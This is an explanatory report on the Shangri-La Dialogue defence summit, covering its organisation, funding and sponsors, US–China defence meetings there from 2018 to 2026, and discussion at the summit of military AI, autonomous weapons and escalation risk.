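# The Shangri-La Dialogue and Military AI in US–China Defence Diplomacy

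## What is the Shangri-La Dialogue, and how do governments use it?

The Shangri-La Dialogue is a yearly security summit in Singapore, usually held over a weekend in late May or early June. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, has run it since 2002 at the Shangri-La Hotel, which gave the summit its name. It did not take place in 2020 or 2021 because of the pandemic. Defence ministers, military chiefs, intelligence officials, scholars, journalists and arms-company executives attend. The summit gives US and Chinese defence officials one of their few regular chances to meet in person, though the rank of China's delegates varies. Much of the recent discussion has been about military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces, from intelligence and planning to targeting and weapons.

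### Why a think tank runs it

In the 1990s Asia had no regular meeting for defence ministers. William Perry, the US defence secretary, and Chavalit Yongchaiyudh, the Thai defence minister, each proposed one in 1996, but neither proposal succeeded. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a security meeting built around the association of Southeast Asian states, already existed, but foreign ministers led it and many people found it unwieldy.

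At the Munich security conference, a yearly gathering of mostly Western ministers and experts, John Chipman, then head of the IISS, noticed how little attention the Asian officials got and concluded that Asia needed a defence meeting of its own. In February 2001 Chipman took the idea to S.R. Nathan, Singapore's president. Nathan offered the help of a local research institute, the cabinet approved the idea, and the defence ministry supported it. About a dozen deputy ministers and ministerial representatives attended the first summit, and Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, led the American delegation. In 2004 the IISS opened an office in Singapore to run the event by itself.

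Officials who want to meet discreetly can do so more easily at an event run by a private institute, according to IISS's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 30 September 2024* (2024). Neither side has to invite the other or explain why it accepted an invitation.

### One weekend

Singapore's defence ministry, MINDEF, expected 44 countries at the meeting of 29 to 31 May 2026, with 54 ministerial-level delegates and more than 42 defence chiefs and senior defence officials (*Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue*, 2026). During the meeting, Bastian Giegerich, who now heads the IISS, put the number of nations at more than 46, the Singapore news site Mothership reported in *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026). Attendance is not limited to officials, and in its record of the 2024 proceedings, the IISS (2024) counted 581 delegates from 50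 national delegations and three international organisations, and more than 300 journalists.

The summit opens on Friday evening with a keynote address. Since 2009 a head of state or government has usually given it, and in 2026 the speaker was Tô Lâm, Vietnam's president and Communist Party chief. Plenary sessions for all delegates fill much of Saturday and Sunday. In these sessions, ministers speak on the record and then take questions from the floor, also on the record. The 2026 summit had six plenaries, and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke on Saturday morning.

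Officials' answers to questions can matter more than their speeches, because no ministry has cleared the answers in advance. In 2024 a *Financial Times* reporter asked Ferdinand Marcos Jr, the Philippine president, whether China would cross a red line if its water cannon killed a Filipino sailor. Marcos replied that a death caused by a wilful act would be very close to an act of war. The next morning a delegate asked Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, whether such a death would require the United States to defend the Philippines under their treaty. Austin declined to answer, which showed the audience that Washington would not go as far as Manila in public.

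Special sessions are smaller panels, each on a single subject, that run at the same time. They began in 2003 as strictly off-the-record groups so that officials could speak more freely. By 2024 the IISS was live-streaming all six of them. There were three in 2026. Live-streaming lets outsiders follow the discussion but makes officials less candid, so the freer talk now has to happen elsewhere.

Governments do most of their business at the dialogue in bilaterals, which are private meetings between two delegations. The organisers set rooms aside, and a delegation might fit in 15 to 20 half-hour meetings. The IISS arranged 91 bilaterals in 2024 and believes that hundreds of government meetings took place in all. Half an hour, part of which may go to interpreting, is enough to deliver a warning, agree that staff should talk or repair a quarrel. In 2026 Malaysia's defence minister complained on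 stage that Norway had cancelled an export licence for missiles, and Norway's defence minister later apologised for the cancellation in a sideline meeting between the two. Outsiders usually know about a bilateral only from its readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately, and these may differ.

Singapore's defence minister also hosts private meals for visiting ministers. Mothership reported two lunches in 2026, each with more than 15 defence ministers. According to MINDEF's *Ministers Agree on Importance of Credible Partnerships to Secure Global Peace* (2026), 31 ministers and representatives attended one of his roundtables, where they discussed investment in emerging technologies and the need to keep channels of communication open. The summary does not attribute views to individual countries.

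### No communiqué

The delegations do not negotiate a joint statement. The meeting was designed this way from the start, which explains much about what it can achieve.

Governments at the Shangri-La Dialogue don't have to agree on a joint statement, so rivals can attend without compromising on wording. Where ministers must issue a common text, their officials spend weeks beforehand negotiating it, and under a consensus rule any one of them can block it. The Dialogue also gives rivals a place to criticise each other publicly. After the 2014 summit, at which Japan's prime minister, the US defence secretary and Chinese representatives traded harsh accusations, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Of peace, war, and think tanks* asked whether a think tank could start a war and whether public diplomacy really helps peace. That concern is fair for the plenaries but weaker for the bilateral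 meetings, where the same people meet without an audience.

The drawback is that the summit produces no collective commitment. If a minister promises restraint in a speech there, no agreed text exists against which to measure that government's conduct a year later. Governments that want a written agreement have to find their own signatories. Two agreements announced on the summit weekend in 2026 were among countries that already wanted to work together. In one, a group of 17 countries, by Mothership's count, launched voluntary principles for protecting undersea cables and pipelines, called GUIDE. Singapore had led the work, its defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, told the summit (MINDEF, 2026). A year earlier it had co-sponsored a paper on the same subject with Brunei and Thailand at the formal meeting of ASEAN defence ministers, but it also wanted like-minded partners from other regions. The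 Dialogue provided a venue and press coverage for the launch. In the other agreement, Australia, Britain and the United States announced a joint project on uncrewed undersea vehicles.

### Track 1 or Track 1.5?

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials acting for their governments, Track 2 talks involve only private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. These terms are not always used so strictly. *Defence diplomacy and regional military cooperation*, a survey of the region's defence forums, extends Track 2 to talks that officials attend in a private capacity. Its example is the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific, a network of national research centres that has supplied the ASEAN Regional Forum with memoranda since the 1990s.

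The IISS describes the Shangri-La Dialogue as primarily Track 1, saying that it reserves speaking roles for government officials. Others call it Track 1.5 because a private body convenes it, and analysts, executives and journalists attend and ask questions. Each label fits part of the event. Ministers speak for their governments in the plenary sessions, as do delegations in the bilateral meetings, which are Track 1 by any definition. The special sessions are more mixed. One panel in 2026 included the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who represents no state.

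How a remark can be interpreted depends partly on who made it and in what capacity. One of the people who questioned Marcos in 2024 was Xu Hui, a serving major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, who heads the international college of China's National Defense University. Xu suggested that recent Philippine actions had put regional peace at risk. Because he was both a military officer and the head of an academic college, a foreign ministry could treat the question as policy or as one scholar's opinion, and Beijing could later do the same.

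The IISS uses the term Track 1.5 only for smaller events. Unlike a summit of nearly 600 people, these workshops have a specific task to finish. At one on India-China relations, held in Singapore in July 2024, senior officials looked for confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons.

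### What Singapore does and gets

The IISS, which organises the dialogue, shares control of it with the host, Singapore's government. When the IISS cancelled the 2021 dialogue because of the pandemic, it did so "in close consultation with the Singapore Government", according to MINDEF's *Statement on Cancellation of Shangri-La Dialogue 2021* (2021). The decision was formally the think tank's, but it could not have brought dozens of ministers into Singapore without the government's consent.

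Singapore supplies money, police and ceremony, including a reception its president gave in 2026 at the Istana, the official residence. In return, the region's defence ministers come to a country of about six million people. Over the last two days of the 2026 summit, Chan met the ministers or representatives of Brunei, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Korea, Australia, Japan and Germany, according to MINDEF's *Minister for Defence Strengthens Defence Ties with Counterparts on Second Day* (2026) and *Minister for Defence Reinforces Defence Ties with Counterparts on Third Day* (2026). Chan was also due to host a breakfast for the Five Power Defence Arrangements, which link Singapore with Australia, Britain, Malaysia and New Zealand, and to co-host another for ASEAN ministers before Singapore takes the ASEAN chair in 2027. Hosting the summit also improves Singapore's standing. The ministry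 calls it an "open and neutral" platform, as quoted in The Straits Times's *47 Countries to Attend 22nd Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore* (2025), and Singapore, as a small state between two large ones, has good reason to want to be described the same way.

### Who sets the agenda

Each January the IISS convenes a Sherpa Meeting in Singapore, where senior defence officials and officers discuss the region's problems and help to shape the Dialogue's programme. The name comes from the diplomats' term for officials who prepare a summit. MINDEF's *Chan Chun Sing* (2026) records that the 2026 meeting ran from 18 to 20 January and that academics also attended.

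The IISS also contributes its own research to the summit. Its staff in Singapore edit the annual *Asia-Pacific Regional Security Assessment*, which the institute launches there. The 2024 volume had chapters on military exercises, crisis management, India's regional role, Myanmar, Chinese disinformation and air-to-air combat. That year's summit included special sessions on Myanmar and on how AI and other technology affect warfare, but the volume had no chapter on the second topic. The book gives delegates common facts on some of the subjects they discuss, but it does not set the programme.

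### Who pays

The IISS says its income comes from sales of data and publications, host-nation support for conferences, corporate sponsorship, research, consultancy and donations. This description appears on the website of the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. The sums for IISS events are in the accounts.

| £ million, year to 30 September | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the Shangri-La Dialogue | 5.5 | 5.9 |
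| Income from all dialogues, conferences and lectures | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Government funding received for all of these | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Cost of all of these, with shared overheads | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Governments therefore covered roughly four-fifths of the events budget in 2024 and nearly all of it in 2023. These shares are approximate because the IISS may receive money in one year and book it as income in another. The figures also include the institute's other large summit, in Bahrain, and the note on event income has no separate line for Singapore or for any company. In 2024 the events earned about £3 million more than they cost, while research and publications both ran at a loss. The IISS needs the Dialogue to continue, so it has to keep the host, the sponsors and the ministers who attend content.

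The companies that sponsor the summit are mostly arms makers. The top-tier sponsors in 2024 were Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. Technology firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Oracle, Palantir and Anduril, sponsored it at a lower level. The American firm Palantir was a sponsor again in 2025, and the German firm Helsing was one in 2026.

Palantir and Helsing both sell military AI. Palantir is best known for AI decision support, which is software that sorts data or proposes targets and actions while a person formally decides. Helsing makes both software and strike drones. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so whether such a drone counts as one depends on how its user sets it up. Any rules that governments might agree on for either kind of system would affect what these firms can sell.

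The concern about independence is that companies with a stake in the rules help fund the meeting where ministers discuss them. The IISS answers that "it alone decides what activities to conduct" and that it owes allegiance to no government or other organisation. It publishes a policy on financial transparency and trains its staff in it, draws its income from many sources, and gives its trustees the final decision on donors. Outsiders have to take these internal safeguards largely on trust.

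No public evidence shows that a sponsor has chosen a topic or a speaker. The 2024 summit had a session on AI and future warfare, and its sponsors included several AI companies, but by then most defence ministries wanted to discuss the subject anyway. In 2026 speakers brought up AI at almost every session, including one on strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to strike first or escalate. Some of their comments about AI were hostile, which a sponsor hoping for favourable treatment would not have wanted. The sponsorship contracts and planning correspondence would show whether sponsors influenced the programme, but they are private.

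Arms companies' access to ministers is easier to see. The chief executive of BAE Systems attended the 2024 summit alongside ministers who buy its products, and *Global tensions set to stalk Singapore's flagship defence summit*, a Reuters preview by Kok and Torode (2026), listed weapons makers among the regular guests. According to the figures in the accounts, though, governments have more financial influence over the IISS's events.

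## When have US and Chinese defence officials met there, and what came of it?

Between 2018 and 2026, the US defence secretary and China's defence minister held three bilateral meetings at the Shangri-La Dialogue, in 2019, 2022 and 2024. In 2023 both attended, but the Chinese minister refused to meet. In the other years, either China sent no minister or the summit was not held. The 2024 meeting is the most useful to study because it dealt with two specific promises whose outcomes are known.

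### Whom China sends

In 2007, Zhang Qinsheng, a deputy chief of the PLA's general staff, led China's delegation. In 2011, Liang Guanglie became the first Chinese defence minister to attend, and no Chinese defence minister attended again until 2019.

| Year | US defence secretary | Head of China's delegation | Bilateral between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | James Mattis | He Lei, Academy of Military Sciences | No |
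| 2019 | Patrick Shanahan (acting) | Wei Fenghe, minister | Yes |
| 2020–21 | No summit | No summit | No |
| 2022 | Lloyd Austin | Wei Fenghe, minister | Yes |
| 2023 | Lloyd Austin | Li Shangfu, minister | China refused |
| 2024 | Lloyd Austin | Dong Jun, minister | Yes |
| 2025 | Pete Hegseth | Hu Gangfeng, National Defense University | No |
| 2026 | Pete Hegseth | Meng Xiangqing, National Defense University | No |

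Hu was a rear admiral and the university's vice-president. Meng is a major general and a professor there, and brought Cui Tiankai, a former vice foreign minister, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). These two delegations look like a retreat compared with the run of ministers from 2019 to 2024, but they are less unusual over a longer period, since officers from a military academy also led the delegation in 2018. A military professor can argue China's case on a panel but, unlike a minister, cannot agree anything for the PLA with a US defence secretary.

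### From a withdrawn invitation to a handshake

Ten days before the 2018 summit, the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise that the United States hosts around Hawaii. Mattis told the summit that this was an initial response to China placing weapons on disputed islands in the South China Sea. No Chinese minister was in Singapore to respond. Mattis met President Xi Jinping in Beijing later that month.

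Shanahan and Wei met in 2019. Shanahan gave Wei a book of photographs showing ships passing fuel to North Korean vessels near China's coast, in breach of UN sanctions. The gift was an implied criticism of China, which was easier to make in a private meeting.

Austin took office in January 2021, during the summit's two-year gap, and first spoke to Wei, by telephone, in April 2022. When they met in Singapore that June, they talked mostly about Taiwan, and a Chinese spokesman said afterwards that Wei had warned of war if anyone split the island from China. Less than two months later, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China cut off military communications in response. AI is not known to have come up in either the 2019 or the 2022 bilateral meeting.

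In 2023 Beijing turned down the Pentagon's request for a meeting between Austin and Li because Li was under US sanctions. Washington had imposed them in 2018, when he ran the PLA's weapons-buying department, over China's purchase of Russian fighter aircraft and air-defence missiles. American officials argued that the sanctions did not stop Li from meeting Austin, but Beijing wanted them lifted first. The two men shook hands at the opening dinner but had no substantive talk.

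### Austin and Dong, May 2024

Military contacts resumed after President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Austin and Dong spoke by video on 16 April 2024 and met in Singapore on 31 May.

According to the Pentagon's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting*, Austin "reaffirmed" the announcement by Biden and Xi that theatre commanders, the officers who run each side's forces in a region, would resume telephone conversations "in the coming months". He also "welcomed plans" to convene a working group on crisis communications by the end of the year. Both plans predated the Singapore meeting, but it was useful for the ministers to confirm them when the channel had just reopened.

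The other items on the American list were disagreements over PLA activity around Taiwan after its change of president, freedom of navigation in the South China Sea, China's support for Russia's arms industry, and North Korea.

The Chinese account had a different emphasis. According to Prensa Latina's *Chinese and US defense heads meet in Singapore* (2024), defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian said Dong had described the stability in relations between the two militaries as hard-won and worth valuing. GPB, an American public broadcaster, reported that Dong also accused Washington of sending "serious and wrong signals" to Taiwanese separatists, because the State Department had congratulated Taiwan's new president on taking office. Both sides thus wanted the public to know that they had talked and that they had not given way on Taiwan.

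The Pentagon's readout does not mention AI. Neither do press reports of Wu's briefing, though they cover only parts of it. There is therefore no public evidence that the two ministers discussed military AI at the one summit in recent years where they had a full meeting. The subject may still have come up, since governments choose what to put in a readout.

### What became of the two promises

The commanders' calls came first, in September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads US forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke by video with the head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. The Watch, an American military magazine, mentions the call in an article that is otherwise pessimistic about such contacts. It quotes Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, who complained in October 2025 that China had resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road".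 A commander who has spoken to his counterpart once is better off than one who never has, but a call doesn't set rules for what either should do in a crisis.

The same month, officials from the two defence ministries held policy talks, which the Pentagon presented as following from the bilateral meeting in Singapore. That account is the most direct official link between the meeting and later work.

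The ministers' talks then broke off in November 2024, when Dong declined Austin's offer to meet at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos. China cited US arms sales to Taiwan. A senior American defence official doubted that this was the real reason and listed others China had given in recent years, including sanctions and the row over a Chinese spy balloon, according to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. Xi had met Biden in Peru only days earlier, so Beijing was still willing to talk to Washington at other levels. Refusing a defence meeting lets China show displeasure and lose little, because the presidents and diplomats can keep talking. American officials conceded to Robertson that the defence talks accomplish little in themselves, but they still wanted to hold them regularly.

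Top-level contact resumed under Hegseth, but outside the Shangri-La Dialogue. Hegseth and Dong held a video call in September 2025 and first met in person in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, a day after President Donald Trump's summit with Xi. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Hegseth raised "serious concerns" about Chinese activity around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. In December, Pentagon official Alvaro Smith hosted PLA Major General Ye Jiang in Washington for the 19th round of annual policy talks. Smith supported "a wider range" of military communications, according to the Pentagon's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025).

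The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group has also continued, and the two militaries held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the US side and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the PLA's, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which draws on the US announcement. The two sides agreed that practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels, but announced no specific measure. China's defence ministry said they discussed carrying out the presidents' consensus and avoiding miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither account mentions AI.

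The group described in the November 2026 statements is probably the one Austin welcomed in 2024, since the purpose and most of the name match, but neither government drew the connection in those statements. The American announcement called the group annual, and a yearly group that first met in late 2024 would have reached only its third meeting, not its fourth. The count probably starts with the first Crisis Communications Working Group, which the Pentagon and the PLA held by video in October 2020. One meeting a year from 2024 would then make four. If so, the ministers in Singapore were reviving a body that had lapsed. The November statements don't date the earlier meetings, so they don't establish whether the two sides met the end-of-2024 deadline.

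The two navies have also met since the late 1990s under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a confidence-building measure for encounters at sea and in the air. They held its annual session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how well each side had followed the agreed rules of behaviour over the past year, according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). A half-hour bilateral meeting cannot do this work, because it needs officers who know the incidents and an agreed text to compare them with.

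### Has Hegseth been to China?

Hegseth flew to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, becoming the first US defence secretary to visit China since Mattis in 2018. According to a *South China Morning Post* count cited in The Star's *US defence secretary joins Trump on China trip in rare diplomatic move* (2026), no president had taken a defence secretary on a trip to China since Richard Nixon in 1972. China's defence ministry later confirmed that Hegseth and Dong had exchanged views on military ties during the visit (Jiang, *Chinese, US defense chiefs discuss military ties during Trump visit*, 2026).

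In early November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing for a Diplomatic* (2026) reported that Hegseth might make a second visit, this time with Paparo. When a journalist asked about it on 13 November, the Chinese ministry's spokesman said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogues at different levels. By early December there was no report that the trip had taken place.

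Smith gave the American view in the summer of 2026, at a Chinese embassy reception for the PLA's 99th anniversary. *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy* describes the military relationship as "stronger than it has been in years". Generous praise is expected at such an event, so the details are more informative. Smith credited the defence attachés, the regular talks with Ye and the discussions between Hegseth and Dong, and mentioned Singapore only to cite Hegseth's speech on the importance of the Pacific.

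### Hegseth's two speeches

Hegseth had no Chinese minister to meet in 2025 or 2026, so he addressed China in his speeches. In 2025 he called the Chinese threat "imminent", said the Trump administration would not allow an invasion of Taiwan, and urged Asian allies to spend more on defence, as European allies had promised to do. He also told China that "we want to work with you where our shared interests align". The speech nevertheless incensed the Chinese delegates, according to Alan Chong's *Shangri-La Dialogue 2025* (2025), a commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. China's foreign ministry warned the United States not to "play with fire" over Taiwan.

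A year later, two weeks after the Beijing trip, Hegseth said that relations were "better than they've been in many years". Xiao and Heijmans (2026) reported for Bloomberg that he was the first Pentagon chief in more than a decade to leave Taiwan out of the speech. Oh Ei Sun, an analyst at the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, had predicted an address "quite strong against China". In CISS's *Does Pete Hegseth's volte-face on China reflect an America in decline?* (2026), Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel now at Tsinghua University, compared Hegseth to a Sichuan opera performer switching masks and attributed the change to Trump's visit.

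Hegseth's tone had changed more than US policy. He still pressed allies to arm, and said three times that those who long for peace must prepare for war. Speaking after the address, Oh saw no "deliberate rapprochement" in it, according to ARY News' *Pentagon chief says US seeks 'stable equilibrium' with China in Asia*. Hegseth was also dismissive of the venue, calling for "less Shangri-La" and "more ships, more subs".

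AI did come up on the margins. That Saturday evening, at the US embassy in Singapore, Hegseth told a reporter from an American outlet that the two countries had agreed in Beijing to keep discussing whether to set guardrails on AI together. He said he wanted guardrails and also wanted America to keep its advantage (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*). No Chinese official was involved in the interview.

### Why the minister stays away

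The usual explanations for Dong's absence come from analysts and journalists rather than from Beijing, and each has a weak point.

Awkward questions from delegates might make Beijing reluctant to send its defence ministers, but they don't explain why it stopped in 2025. In 2019 a delegate asked Wei about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and his defence of the crackdown as the correct policy made headlines around the world. Chinese ministers still attended the next three summits. Ministers from other countries face awkward questions too. In 2025 someone asked Hegseth why, if Asia came first, the Pentagon had just moved a Patriot air-defence battalion from there to the Middle East, which took 73 cargo flights, as Fortune (2025) recounted.

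Another explanation is the purge of the PLA's leadership. Wei and Li both spoke at the summit, and both have since received suspended death sentences for corruption. Jennifer Parker, an Australian defence scholar, called public speaking "a poisoned chalice" for any Chinese defence minister (Walsh and Abbugao, 2026, *China leaders skip Asia defense summit headlined by US*). But no public evidence connects the convictions with speeches in Singapore. Dong has also met Hegseth in both Kuala Lumpur and Beijing, so the purges can be the reason only if they make speaking in public more dangerous than meeting in private. That is plausible but very hard to test from outside.

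China also sets the agenda at its own forum, the Beijing Xiangshan Forum. Benjamin Ho, who coordinates the China programme at RSIS, argues that Beijing has always seen the Shangri-La Dialogue as tilted towards Western views and relies on Xiangshan to push back. That is surely part of the explanation, but China was already running Xiangshan in 2019, 2023 and 2024, and it still sent a minister to Singapore in each of those years.

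William Choong of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, another Singapore think tank, thinks China does not need to come. Choong told Walsh and Abbugao that China "has truly arrived as a major power" and need not send its minister "to brave a fusillade of questions". This explanation fits 2026 well, because Dong had met Hegseth in Beijing that same month. It fits 2025 less well, because the two had not yet met in person and Singapore would have been an easy place to do so.

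Ho thinks that China loses something by staying away. Its absence let Washington tell the region first what it expected of its partners. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, mocked the Chinese charge that Japan was practising "new militarism", pointing out that China has nuclear weapons and strategic bombers and Japan has neither. No Chinese minister was there to reply. Ho expects China's neighbours to conclude that they are safest building up their own forces alongside the United States.

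Ho and Choong are partly talking about different audiences. Ho is concerned with what Southeast Asian and other governments think of China. Not sending a senior official probably does hurt China with them, though one commentary written days after the summit cannot show that any government changed its plans. Choong's argument is stronger on dealings with Washington. Chinese officials met Hegseth elsewhere, and even without a senior official at the summit, China got a speech that did not mention Taiwan, which Xiao and Heijmans judged a win for Xi, at least for the moment.

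## What has been said there about military AI and autonomous weapons?

Hegseth's 2026 speech mentioned neither AI nor Taiwan, although the summit had been discussing AI for eight years by then. Most of that discussion has been warnings, but on the same weekends governments have announced projects that use AI.

### From cyber security to AI

Cyber security was a topic at the summit before AI was. In 2018 the organisers added the first special session on AI and cyberwarfare, according to Shephard's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*. Experts there wanted governments to act before such threats became too fast to react to in a crisis. Few outsiders heard them, because the only media delegate in the room was from Shephard, a defence publisher. A year later, Shanahan and Wei's public argument over technology was about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Shanahan called it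 too close to its government, and Wei said it was not a military company.

The 2024 summit had a special session called "AI, Cyber Defence and Future Warfare". General Timothy Haugh, then head of US Cyber Command, promoted an American declaration on responsible military AI, a set of voluntary principles endorsed by 55 countries. Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez of Pakistan was more worried about who would get the technology, including small states, armed groups and companies, and asked for international rules on regulation, transparency and access. According to IISS, Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's military committee, reminded the audience that modern war still involves trenches, artillery and soldiers.

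Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, made the most precise demands. Spoljaric (2024) asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 that would ban unpredictable ones and those that target people, and strictly limit the rest. On AI decision support, she asked more loosely for human judgement to "remain central", especially where lives are at risk. According to the IISS's summary of the speech, autonomous weapons without human intervention were already in increasingly widespread use. Spoljaric was more careful in the speech itself, where she said that trends pointed to future use against more kinds of target, for longer, and with fewer chances for people to intervene.

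A 2025 plenary session covered cyber, space and undersea threats, but AI was a small part of it. Judith Collins, New Zealand's defence minister, said that AI and the growing number of connected devices had made networks harder to defend, according to The Star's *Cyber, space, sea threats require new rules, more cooperation* (2025). France's minister, Sébastien Lecornu, wanted "pioneer countries" to write clearer rules for these domains even if some major powers stayed out.

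The main warning about AI that year came in a different plenary, on the spread of weapons. Brekelmans (2025), then the Dutch defence minister, asked in *Toespraak minister van Defensie Ruben Brekelmans Shangri-La* what would happen if AI misread an enemy's intentions, or if machines rather than people climbed the "escalation ladders". He called for "robust, international agreements" on military AI and noted that the Netherlands had held the first summit on the subject in 2023. He did not say what such agreements should forbid.

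### The 2026 panel on strategic stability

The fullest discussion took place on 30 May 2026, in a special session called "Managing Threats to Strategic Stability", where the panel kept returning to AI.

Meng Xiangqing, the head of China's delegation, said the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of the war with Iran, Mothership reported. He believed this could make the forces involved more effective but could also send a war in an uncontrolled direction.

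Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's Army Rocket Force, discussed the point about control in terms of the OODA loop, a military model in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. If AI collapses the loop, he said, "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". He expected people to act irrationally and take extreme actions. Mothership noted that Zakria had been involved in Pakistan's fighting with India in 2025.

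General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, called AI "a huge risk in escalation" but did not propose keeping it out of war, because armies already use it. He cited Ukraine, which has used AI to anticipate Russian attacks, according to Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns*.

Spoljaric's concern was practical. "We don't know where the trigger is pulled," she said, adding that it might be thousands of kilometres away. Red Cross staff have to reach whoever can hold fire while an ambulance passes, and Mothership's account links the growing danger to aid workers and civilians partly to uncertainty about where the decision-makers are. Even a slow system would cause this problem if staff couldn't find the responsible officer.

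### Did AI eclipse nuclear weapons?

After the panel, The Next Web's headline, *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, applied this claim to the whole summit, but the article's first sentence limits it to the panel. Bloomberg also wrote that AI's dangers had "eclipsed" nuclear ones in that discussion, but added that nuclear weapons "still featured heavily".

"Eclipsed" was a journalist's impression of how the time was spent, and the panel did not rank the two. *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Meng said the threat of nuclear war was "not far away, but close at hand". He repeated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and asked the countries with the largest arsenals to resume disarmament.

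The headline fits the rest of the summit even less well. AI came up in most sessions, but that does not show how important speakers considered it, and some ministers did not mention it. In *Toespraak minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius tijdens Shangri-La Dialogue*, Brekelmans's successor, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), discussed drones, cyberattacks, shipping and international law but not AI, one day after the Dutch chief of defence had called it a huge risk.

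### Does faster analysis leave leaders less time?

Zakria argues that AI speeds up observing and orienting, and can also propose a decision. The side that gets through this decision loop first gains an advantage, so its rival has to speed up as well. But people cannot read and judge any faster than before, so Zakria argues that at some point they will either approve what the software proposes without really checking it, or panic. Between nuclear-armed states, one such mistake could start a war that neither side wanted.

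Taken alone, faster analysis gives a leader more time to decide, so the claim that it leaves less is doubtful. The time for a decision is the time until a response would be too late, minus the time needed to analyse the threat and carry out the order. Suppose a missile will land in 20 minutes, staff need 10 minutes to identify it, and an order takes 5 minutes to carry out. The leader has 5 minutes to decide. If software cuts the analysis to 2 minutes, the leader has 13. Detecting a missile by computer does not shorten its flight, although The Next Web warned that a decision-maker might have "seconds rather than minutes or hours" once an AI system detects a threat.

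The leader loses time if AI also helps the attacker. If the attacker uses it to plan a strike that leaves 10 minutes of warning instead of 20, a leader with the same fast software has only 3 minutes, less than before either side had AI. Even the fear of such a strike could do damage, because it may lead a government to let lower-ranking officers, or machines, fire.

A commander can also fill the saved time with more decisions. An officer who gave five minutes to each of a thousand targets would need 83 hours, more than three days without sleep. A larger staff could share the work, but the pressure would still come from the number of targets, which the attacking side chooses. Meng's example from Iran is a case of this. An army could relieve the pressure by choosing fewer targets or adding reviewers, without any agreement with its enemy.

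Extra minutes are useful only if the warning is correct, so Brekelmans's question about misread intentions matters as much as speed. An early false alarm that looks certain could be worse than a slow, doubtful one. In other cases, better analysis can let a government wait. At the 2025 plenary, Antti Häkkänen, Finland's defence minister, said that sensors and other new technologies had made it easier to detect people trying to sabotage undersea cables. A cut cable does not require a response within minutes, so a government can collect evidence before it accuses anybody.

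The warning is therefore most convincing for rivals that are close together and fear losing their weapons in a first strike. India and Pakistan roughly fit that description. The warning is least convincing for slow crises, or where a country's forces would survive an attack and its leaders could safely wait.

Press accounts of the panel include no case in which the speed of AI turned a crisis into a war. In Ukraine and Iran, armies have used AI in wars that were already under way. Admiral Tony Radakin, then Britain's chief of defence, was sceptical about escalation in general at the 2025 summit. "Can we be really careful not to catastrophise?" he asked, rejecting the idea that small incidents suddenly spiral into war, according to the transcript in IISS's *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2025). He was talking about ships rather than AI, and he reasoned that governments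 know the risks and try to manage them "at the time", which is reassuring only if they have enough time to do so.

The same worry came up in September 2026 at Xiangshan, China's own forum. Chu (2026) reports in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* that panellists said AI had dangerously shortened the time for making decisions, while misinformation destroyed public trust before governments could respond.

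### Governments promoting the same technology

Several governments at the summit were also promoting military AI or asking for more of it. *At sea amid ships, cables & drones* (Dobell, 2026) reports that Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, told a plenary in 2026 that the region needed satellite surveillance, autonomous undersea systems, and AI that could track ships' behaviour and work out who was responsible for it. Marles wanted to use these tools against cable sabotage and illegal fishing, which Australia estimates at a third of the catch in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Using AI for this kind of surveillance carries less risk than using it for targeting, though the same data could help a navy find a submarine.

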